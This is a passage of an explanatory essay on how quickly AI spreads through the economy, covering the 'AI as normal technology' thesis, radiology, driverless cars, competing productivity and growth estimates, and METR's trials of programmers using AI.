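Once a good product exists, people have to change how they work. In their September 2025 restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between individual learning, which takes time, and changes that require many people to act together. Individual habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while institutions may hardly change at all. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

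In its most general form, the restated argument is that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Even if a model designs excellent drugs, researchers still have to wait to see whether patients in a trial get better or worse. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of most work, so AI often improves a step that was not causing the delay. If drafting an application takes a tenth of the time needed to get a building permit, instant drafting shortens the process by a tenth at most.

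### Capability and reliability

A reliable AI system does a task correctly nearly every time. METR's best-known time horizon requires success only half the time, which is a reasonable test of capability but too low a success rate for work such as preparing tax returns.

A simple calculation shows why the gap matters more in some jobs than in others. Using AI for a task pays when

saving per task > cost of checking + (rate of uncaught errors × cost of an error)

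Suppose that AI saves $20 a task, nobody checks the results, and one in a hundred is wrong. If an error costs $500, the expected loss is $5 a task, so using AI still saves money. With errors that cost $50,000, the same model has an expected loss of $500 a task, and its error rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.04% to break even. Checking reduces the errors, but careful checking can take as long as doing the work.

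Many errors in medicine can do serious harm, and a tool that looks good in testing can be useless on the ward. Epic, whose medical records software serves about half of American patients, sold a tool meant to warn early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the tool did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The tool may have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, in which case its warnings came too late to help much.

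Benchmarks miss such problems partly because researchers choose tasks they can score. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the complex work that defines a profession. It is easy to score how well AI sorts legal requests by area of law, but AI that could prepare court filings would change the legal profession far more.

The same difficulty affects forecasts. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer "uplift" studies, in which professionals try a tool in realistic conditions. In 2025, these studies generally showed that AI helped modestly.

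Company demonstrations need similar care. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan have a newsletter named after their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. There, they and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Simple operating systems are also a common student project, so the agents may have copied or remembered much of the work. Even so, the five accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. That concession is notable because the essay had used agents as an example of the reliability gap a year earlier.

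### Electric motors

The main historical evidence comes from Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. In 1990, economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even though computers had spread widely. David (1990) answered that an observer in 1900 might have said the same about dynamos, or electric generators.

Light bulbs and central power stations appeared around 1880. In 1899, 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Electrification took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, by David and Wright, connects electricity with a surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations.

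The shape of the buildings caused part of the delay. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory ran its whole production line from one huge engine, so builders stacked the floors around it, and belts drove all the machines at the same speed. Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but didn't change how the work was done.

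Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, attributes the later change to giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then put machines in the order the work required, spread them over a single floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. Devine found that electricity reduced the energy needed to drive machinery, but that the larger benefit was more output from the same labour and capital. Factories also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people, and they learned how by trial and error.

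If AI is similar, a firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that uses a new motor to turn the old shaft. But newer evidence complicates the comparison. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) examines individual North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926. Manufacturers that electrified gained a lot, yet many did not electrify, and the paper's explanation emphasises finance and infrastructure.

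If factory owners waited to switch to electricity because motors were expensive and power lines had not reached them, AI should spread much faster, since it is available over an existing network for a monthly fee. If they waited because they had to redesign the whole plant, AI may spread just as slowly. Both obstacles were probably real, so the history of electricity is a good reason to expect some delay, though it is weak evidence that the delay will last 40 years.

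### Radiologists

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, are the best-known test of whether AI that can do a job's main task will replace the people in that job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said this at a machine learning conference in Toronto. A young doctor writing in The New Republic quotes Hinton's caveat that it might take ten years, which retellings usually omit. The doctor also knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

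Hinton was nearly right about AI's ability to read medical images. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a free model from 2017 that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. The American market had 25 AI radiology products in 2016, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). By early 2026 it had roughly a thousand, based on the count in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* of 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices cleared by regulators, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

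Demand for radiologists still rose. They earned $571,000 on average in 2025, when American programmes offered 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than in 2024.

Hinton explained his mistake in a June 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, whose podcast released the passage as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (Big Technology, 2026). One reason was that demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people use more of it when it gets cheaper. AI helps radiologists read scans faster, which lowers the cost, so hospitals do more scans. Hinton had also misunderstood the job, basing his idea of a radiologist on a former student, a doctor with a physics PhD who "didn't particularly like people" and only interpreted scans.

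The two reasons reinforce each other. According to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article, radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest goes mostly to talking with patients, teaching and administration. If all this other work grew in step with the number of scans, doubling reading speed with AI would cut a radiologist's total time per scan by 18%, and hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once they did 22% more scans. If AI did all the reading, it would take 56% more scans. Teaching doesn't grow with every scan, so the increases would have to be larger than this, but they are not absurd.

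People still read the scans partly because models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when a different hospital uses them. Another reason is that people and machines miss different things. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss only 0.5%. In practice they influence each other, and Knowable Magazine also cites a study in which experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing wrong AI predictions.

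Others think rules are slowing AI's adoption. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes him and disagrees, arguing that the technology isn't ready. Narayanan doubts that radiologists have kept their jobs because they beat AI at any particular skill, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If unreliability is the obstacle, better models would remove it, but they wouldn't change who is legally responsible for a missed tumour.

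Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones and busy with other work. He also doesn't think elastic demand will protect everyone. He expects AI to replace call-centre workers, since cheaper calls won't create much more demand for calls. Kantrowitz replied that some companies find the opposite, with staff spending longer on difficult requests when AI takes the simple ones.

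A job can also survive but become harder to enter. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones and O'Donnell (2026) warn that AI may be absorbing the routine work that beginners learn from. Their figures show a shortage of the technologists who operate the scanners, but not that AI is absorbing beginners' work. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than its size would suggest.

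### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a longer record of missed dates. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none by the end of 2020. In 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service with no one at the wheel to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

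By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Average American drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over that distance, which is still too few to compare deaths with much confidence. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so they cover 270 million miles in less than an hour.

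On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while continuing city rides. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

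The self-driving cars stopped using the freeway despite a very good average safety record, because regulators also care about strange behaviour in situations that most human drivers would handle easily. The cars also share software, so a fault in a few is a reason to stop the whole fleet.

However, driverless cars support the slow-diffusion argument less clearly than radiology does. For most of those two decades, the main obstacle was the technology rather than its adoption, because the cars couldn't drive well enough without a person. Permits, public acceptance and the cost of expanding to new cities have become the main questions only recently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a prediction that driverless technology will still be limited in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure needs and regulatory opposition.

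### How fast chatbots spread

Many people think chatbots have already broken the historical pattern. Surveys found that 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI, which produces text and images, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. The surveys also count a person who asks an occasional question the same as one who uses AI all day. Narayanan puts generative AI's share of American work hours at only 0.5% to 3.5%. That would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points if an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it, though measured effects may differ.

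In their restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The chart compares it with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and with Spotify, which was initially open only to people with an invitation. ChatGPT then took about another year to reach 200 million users. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Most American doctors say they use AI, but that includes software that types up dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

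Narayanan and Kapoor are right that counting users exaggerates how much has changed, but two of these examples are out of date. More than a billion people now use AI, so the early slowdown did not last. Use of the reasoning models also rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, as they acknowledge. A confusing menu had been a large part of why so few people used those models, and OpenAI fixed it in a single release.

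Hours of use are also an imperfect measure. An agent that writes software overnight adds almost nothing to the time a person spends with AI, so surveys of workers will miss more of what AI does as more agents run unattended.

The speed of adoption also varies widely by occupation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches doctors' performance in studies often needs another three to five years for approval, training and integration into clinics. Even in radiology, where many AI products are available, only about half of American practitioners use any.

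### Could AI do the work of adoption?

A capable enough AI system might help redesign the organisation that uses it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, sets out this argument and credits it to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his view, highly capable systems could adapt to each workplace, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job, much as a new employee does. In 2025 OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to adapt its models to their work. Better agents could do much of this work.

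Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the important limits are external. This answer is better for barriers that require someone's permission than for those that require only work. AI can increasingly connect old databases, write down unwritten routines and train staff. But it can't grant itself a medical licence, a favourable court ruling on liability or a patient's consent, however capable it is. It can prepare an application sooner, but officials still have to decide. Part of the dispute with doomers is whether a far more intelligent system could get its way with those officials.

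The argument therefore weakens the case for slow change most in office work with few legal restrictions. The obstacles to change there are largely a lack of knowledge and the effort required, and AI reduces both.

### Competitors and attackers

An industry can change even if its existing firms don't, because a new firm built around AI can take their customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that deployment will speed up if organisations see real productivity gains and competitive advantages. This seems right for software or translation, where a newcomer needs little capital and customers can switch easily. But nobody can open a rival air traffic control system, and a hospital that is slow to adopt AI may have no competitor nearby.

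Small and medium-sized businesses, which employ about 60% of the world's workers, often lack the money or expertise to integrate AI. But more efficient rivals could put such firms out of business, so their slow adoption may hold back the economy less than it seems.

But competition can spread AI without producing much benefit. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more motions, each has to keep using it to avoid falling behind, and the case gets no cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor see such arms races in legal services and scientific research. Rapid adoption in these fields would show that organisations can move quickly, but society could still benefit slowly.

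Attackers face fewer obstacles to using AI than firms or hospitals do. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without the slow work of changing an organisation. They are relatively calm about misuse for a separate reason, which is that defenders can use the same tools and society can become more resilient. Someone can therefore consistently expect both slow economic change and sudden security problems, as the journalist Derek Thompson does.

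### A thesis that may fit almost anything

Thompson (2026) admires the original essay, but his account shows how broadly "normal" can be used. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* lists financial bubbles, powerful monopolies, lost jobs, early safety chaos and arms races as normal effects of new technology. If AI caused all of these within ten years, most people would not call the decade normal.

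The EA Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects to using the word "normal" for the capabilities it is meant to cover. In an interview, Narayanan described a fairly near future in which, as the post understands him, chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. The post argues that such systems would have to think much as people do, which the term "normal technology" hardly suggests.

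In a restatement of their thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor call it "almost tautological". Its core in that version is that a long chain of causes connects a new capability to its effects on society. This invites the complaint that the thesis could be true whether the chain took 40 years or four. Current evidence does little to settle how long it will take, because the small economic effects so far are consistent with both slow integration and the early stage of a boom, when firms are still paying to reorganise and have yet to see the gains.

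The claim that transformation will take decades is a forecast, though, and doesn't follow from the near-tautology. It would be wrong if hospitals, courts and schools reorganised around AI within a few years of its becoming good enough. Fast change in a few lightly regulated trades wouldn't refute it, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect sectors to move at different speeds. They admit that the forecast is more likely to fail if AI systems learn to improve themselves, and that if it fails, it will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

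## How much economic growth could AI produce?

Slow adoption would hold growth down, but economists' estimates of how much AI will add to it differ by a factor of about thirty. Haskel and Corrado cite a review in which estimates of AI's addition to labour productivity growth over a decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, the low estimate would make output per hour about 1% higher than without AI, and the high estimate would make it about 40% higher. The economists mostly use similar models but put different numbers into them. Some people at AI companies expect far more, with the whole economy growing by at least 10% a year.

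### Acemoglu's calculation

The low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem, which links savings on particular tasks to the productivity of the whole economy:

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. If AI cuts costs by 10% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity rises by 0.5%. This calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, which applies to small changes in a competitive economy, where workers and machines are already employed roughly where they are most valuable. Moving a few of them therefore adds almost nothing to the direct savings.

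To find the share affected, Acemoglu started with a study in which GPT-4 rated more than 19,000 work tasks. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. Weighted by wages, the exposed tasks came to 20% of the economy. But AI also costs money to install and run. A separate study of computer vision, the technology that interprets images, found that AI would be worth using for only 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied that figure to all AI:

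0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6% of the economy

For the cost saving, he averaged two experiments. People writing press releases and short reports finished 40% faster with ChatGPT, and customer service staff with an AI assistant worked 14% faster. That gives an average saving of 27% on labour. Labour is only 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so the overall saving is smaller:

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4%

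Multiplying the two results gives the productivity gain:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with a clear measure of success. He classed about 27% of the exposed work as hard, including much diagnosing and advising, and guessed that AI would save only 7% of labour costs on that work. This lowers the estimated productivity gain to 0.53%. GDP would rise somewhat more than productivity, since firms also invest in new equipment. His main estimates are that AI would add between 0.93% and 1.16% to GDP over the decade, or up to 1.56% if investment responds more strongly.

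### Which assumption matters most

In the same year, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the formula Acemoglu used. They estimate that AI could add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.07. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs. The last column below shows how Acemoglu's 0.66% changes when only one of his inputs is replaced with theirs.

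| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour in those tasks | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four together | | | 6.8% |

The first two inputs, which determine how much of the economy AI reaches, account for most of the difference. Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on the second. The computer vision study found that AI was worth using for 23% of tasks at the prices of the time, so keeping that figure for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, AI would be worth using for about half of the tasks within a decade. Acemoglu answers that chips are only part of the cost, since firms also need data and programmers.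 That is a reason to expect the share to rise more slowly, but not to hold it at 23%. When he tests costs falling by 10% a year, the ten-year gain rises to only about 0.9%.

Their exposure figure is more doubtful. It comes from a study that compared AI with human abilities rather than specific tasks, and such comparisons tend to count work that AI affects only slightly. Combining this figure with a 40% saving probably overstates the gain, because the saving comes from experiments on work especially suited to AI.

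In Acemoglu's formula, a mediocre tool used throughout the economy adds far more than a perfect one used in a small part of it. If AI eliminated all the labour in his 4.6% of the economy, the ten-year gain would still be only 2.5%. If it saved his modest 27% of labour in every task, the gain would be 14.4%, or under 1.5% a year. So no plausible inputs to the formula would produce double-digit annual growth.

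Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise global GDP by 7% and add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. The productivity figure measures output per worker, which also rises when firms buy more equipment, so it should be compared with Acemoglu's GDP estimate of roughly 0.1 points a year. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* falls between the two. It accounts for the speed of adoption and purchases between industries, and estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to total factor productivity growth.

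Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI is as important as those technologies, it should add about as much, but the skeptics mainly dispute that premise.

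### Acemoglu in 2026

Acemoglu has barely changed his estimates. In June 2026 he still expected AI to raise total factor productivity by about 0.55% over a decade and to automate about 5% of tasks profitably (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He said that really large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he thinks is some way off.

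Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* reports that Acemoglu explained his 5% estimate again in July, in the first issue of The Humanist Review, a Microsoft AI magazine. He predicts that by the end of the decade AI will be able to do simple office work amounting to about 20% of the economy, and that firms will automate about a quarter of that within ten years, according to a Chinese translation of the essay, 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He admits that models have improved much faster than he expected, but he sees few applications that spread easily and change how firms produce things.

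His example is speech recognition. In 1997 he began using Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was already about 95% accurate. The company that bought its maker in 2000 soon went bankrupt, and later owners turned to medical and business customers. He says dictation on a personal computer is only slightly better now than in 2000. This is an odd choice of evidence, since one firm's bankruptcy is bad luck and AI has many competing developers, but it does show that a working technology can go decades without being made into a good product.

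The 2024 paper based the "quarter" on the computer vision study, while the essay bases it on the slow spread of electricity, computers and earlier computer vision. The 20% is harder to defend. It was an estimate of what AI would be able to do, so it should probably have gone up if models have beaten expectations by a wide margin. Acemoglu also left out any gains from AI changing how science works, because he thought large ones were unlikely within ten years. That assumption looks less safe after the mathematical results of 2026, although a theorem can take decades to affect GDP.

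His view seems to have shifted a little. In *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026), he calls 10% job displacement within a decade likely. Displaced jobs aren't the same as automated tasks, but if 10% replaced the 4.6% in his formula, the productivity gain would still be only 1.4% over ten years.

### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem is about small changes, and large ones can run into a limit. Suppose a consultant finishes one report a day, spending four hours drafting it and four hours checking it. If AI makes the drafting instant, the consultant can check all day and finish two. Better drafting can't raise output any further, because checking now takes the whole day. If the people who used to draft can't do the checking, output won't even double.

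The same reasoning gives a limit for any share of the work. If AI makes 90% of the work instant, output can rise at most tenfold, and at 99% it can rise at most a hundredfold. Most of the possible gain comes at the end, when only a few tasks are left. Annual growth also depends on how long the change takes. Doubling output over ten years means growth of about 7% a year, while doubling it over thirty years means about 2.3%, which few people would notice.

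Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls such bottlenecks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives his favourite example. A desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, and American growth stayed at around 2% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that computers can do enormous calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which ones are worth doing. He adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

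The consultant's limit is strict because every report needs both drafting and checking. In a whole economy, people can partly switch to whatever has become cheap. A client might accept five lightly checked drafts in place of one careful report. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is zero when tasks must go together in fixed proportions and rises as one task can more easily take the place of another. In a model like Acemoglu's, if AI makes a share *a* of tasks free, σ is below 1 and workers can move to the tasks that are left, then

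maximum output = (1 / (1 − *a*))^(1 / (1 − σ))

relative to output before. With half of all tasks free, output at most doubles when σ is 0. It can quadruple when σ is 0.5, the value Acemoglu uses, and rise 32-fold when σ is 0.8. At 1 or above there is no limit. So a number that most people have never heard of, and that economists can estimate only from past technologies, makes the difference between a good decade and a science fiction economy.

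In their 2026 paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of weak links to American data. Automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave on the paper. Since growth has been about 2% a year, decades of machines and software added only about one percentage point a year.

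Their forecasts vary widely by scenario. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critique of the paper, cites forecasts that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become visible only after 2100. But in their fastest scenario, which assumes that progress like that in computer chips spreads to everything, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) by the blogger Bayesian Investor. He expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than in any of their scenarios. Weak links therefore delay very fast growth until AI can do nearly everything, but they don't rule it out.

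### How growth could explode

In an ordinary economy, investment has diminishing returns. A firm that buys a second computer for each employee gains little, because it has no more people to use them. If AI and robots can do nearly all the work, the firm can buy the workers too. Output can then grow in step with capital, and

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

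If an economy invests 25% of its output, a dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is about 3%. If a dollar spent on AI and robots produced $1.50 of output a year instead, growth would be over 30%. It would still be about 17% if 20% of the machines wore out each year, which is more realistic for computer chips. Full automation would therefore lead to explosive growth only if the artificial workers were also cheap compared with what they produce.

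In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments for and against explosive growth, which they define as growth about ten times faster than is usual in today's richest economies. An AI workforce could expand quickly, since copying software and building chips is faster than raising children. Automating many tasks over a few years would also produce a large one-off jump in output. And a bigger AI workforce could do more research, so that doubling the inputs more than doubles output and growth keeps speeding up. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against much confidence in that number.

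*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, links the computing power that goes into AI to the share of tasks AI can do, and links that share to economic output. Some of the output then pays for more computing power, though adjustment costs slow this reinvestment. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to do roughly 50% to 70% of tasks.

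Very high growth is possible for a while even if weak links matter. If AI made 30% of tasks free and everything else stayed in fixed proportion, output could rise by 43%, or about 20% a year if spread over two years. Growth would then fall back unless AI took on more tasks or investment kept rising. GATE's high growth rates depend partly on automation happening fast.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a newer working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes three scenarios up to 2030, ranging from slow to explosive growth. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

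These scenarios differ less from the older estimates in their inputs than in their results. According to MIT Stone Center, AI takes over about 4% of work in the modest scenario, close to Acemoglu's 4.6%. In the extreme scenario the share is 30%, the same as Aghion and Bunel's first two inputs give. But the extreme scenario reaches 30% in six years instead of ten and assumes much larger savings on each task. Its productivity gain averages only about 2 percentage points a year, so growth of 15% must depend heavily on automation speeding up towards 2030 and on an investment boom.

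### Why it might not happen

Ben Moll and Alex Imas are unusual among skeptics of explosive growth because they agree with the technologists about AI itself. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they write that an explosion in capabilities is already under way. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and treat 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They suggest thinking about future income levels first and growth rates second. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, while growth of 16.6% multiplies it by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30. They have bet that American GDP per person will not grow by 15% in any year up to 2033.

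One of their objections is that when AI makes some things very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and more on what AI can't supply, such as care from another person or land in a desirable city. As that spending grows, so does the share of the economy that AI can't automate. This is the weak-links argument applied to what people buy. It fails only if AI learns to do nearly everything or people come to accept from machines what they now want from each other. People may accept more than economists expect, but land will still be scarce.

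Factories need energy and raw materials, so an economy can't double every year forever, but this limit is hard to use in a forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who argue from physical limits rarely work out where those limits lie. A limit at a hundred times today's output would still leave room for decades of very fast growth. In the near term, the time needed to build power stations and chip factories seems a better objection to forecasts of fast growth than physical limits.

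Regulation could slow AI-driven growth, since governments can refuse permits or require that a person do a job. But to prevent explosive growth permanently, most large economies would have to hold back, because any that didn't would soon outgrow the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu list the strength of the regulatory response among the main open questions, and there is little evidence on how governments would act with that much money at stake.

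Growth also depends on someone buying the output. If wages fall and the gains go to people who already have more than they spend, firms may see no reason to build new factories. Those people could invest the money, and investment counts towards GDP, but they will invest only if they expect customers later. Moll and Imas also warn that AI-driven cyberattacks could destroy part of what AI creates.

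The historical evidence is inconclusive. In the Asterisk debate *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu argues that growth sped up dramatically after the invention of farming and again with the industrial revolution, and that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up. The reply is that a model becomes less reliable the further conditions move from those it was built for. Catch-up growth is also weak support for the argument, because those countries could copy existing technology.

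GDP is also a poor measure of how much better off people are. Moll and Imas point out that it may miss some of AI's benefits, while Acemoglu worries that it may count harmful uses of AI as growth. He calculates that manipulative uses could add 2% to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72%. He bases this on a study of what students would pay for social media and what they would pay for everyone they know to leave it.

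### Where the estimates differ

Most of the gap between forecasts of 0.66% growth in ten years and 30% in one comes from five numbers. The modest forecasts differ mainly in the share of work that AI will take over within a decade, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. The saving on each task matters less. Double-digit growth also requires either a high elasticity of substitution or automation of nearly all tasks, so that the tasks AI can't do don't hold back the rest. Artificial workers must also produce far more each year than they cost to build. The last number is how much AI speeds up research. Acemoglu sets it at zero for the next ten years, and it matters most in the models that predict explosive growth.

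As firms adopt AI, economists can measure how widely they use it and how much it saves them. The other numbers are harder to estimate because no economy has yet had machines that could do most of its work.

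## What has AI done to work and productivity so far?

Since the release of ChatGPT, researchers have looked for AI's effects by timing people at work, surveying executives, and tracking payrolls and national accounts. Most of the effects they have found are small. In November 2026 the writer Richard Hanania asked why: "Where is the growth? The job loss?" He thinks the lack of disruption is more puzzling because people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right.

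### Programmers with and without AI

Programming should show gains early, because programmers adopted AI quickly and can test the code it writes. The first experiments found large gains. In a 2023 trial, people with an AI assistant wrote a simple web server in 56% less time than people without one. But writing a simple web server is a standard exercise, and the model had probably seen many versions of it in training.

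Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested AI on real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who maintain large public software projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 bugs to fix and features to add, which took about two hours each on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

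The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. At that rate, a job that needed 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes, but they would think it had taken 80. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings than the programmers did, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

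Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew far more about their projects than a model could get from the files. The AI slowed them down even though they were free to leave it off, probably because they misjudged when it would help or found working with it less tiring.

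Skeptics often cite this trial, but it covers only 16 people, using tools from early 2025 on unusually large, mature projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that AI might help a lot on small new projects. The more lasting result is the gap between how fast participants thought they worked and their measured times, because much of the evidence on AI and productivity relies on self-reports.

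METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

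Taken alone, neither new result rules out zero effect. METR thinks AI did speed these programmers up and that the experiment understates the speedup, because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI halved the time for three tasks in ten and made no difference to the rest, the true average saving would be 15%, assuming all the tasks were equally long. But if programmers kept those three tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving would be zero.

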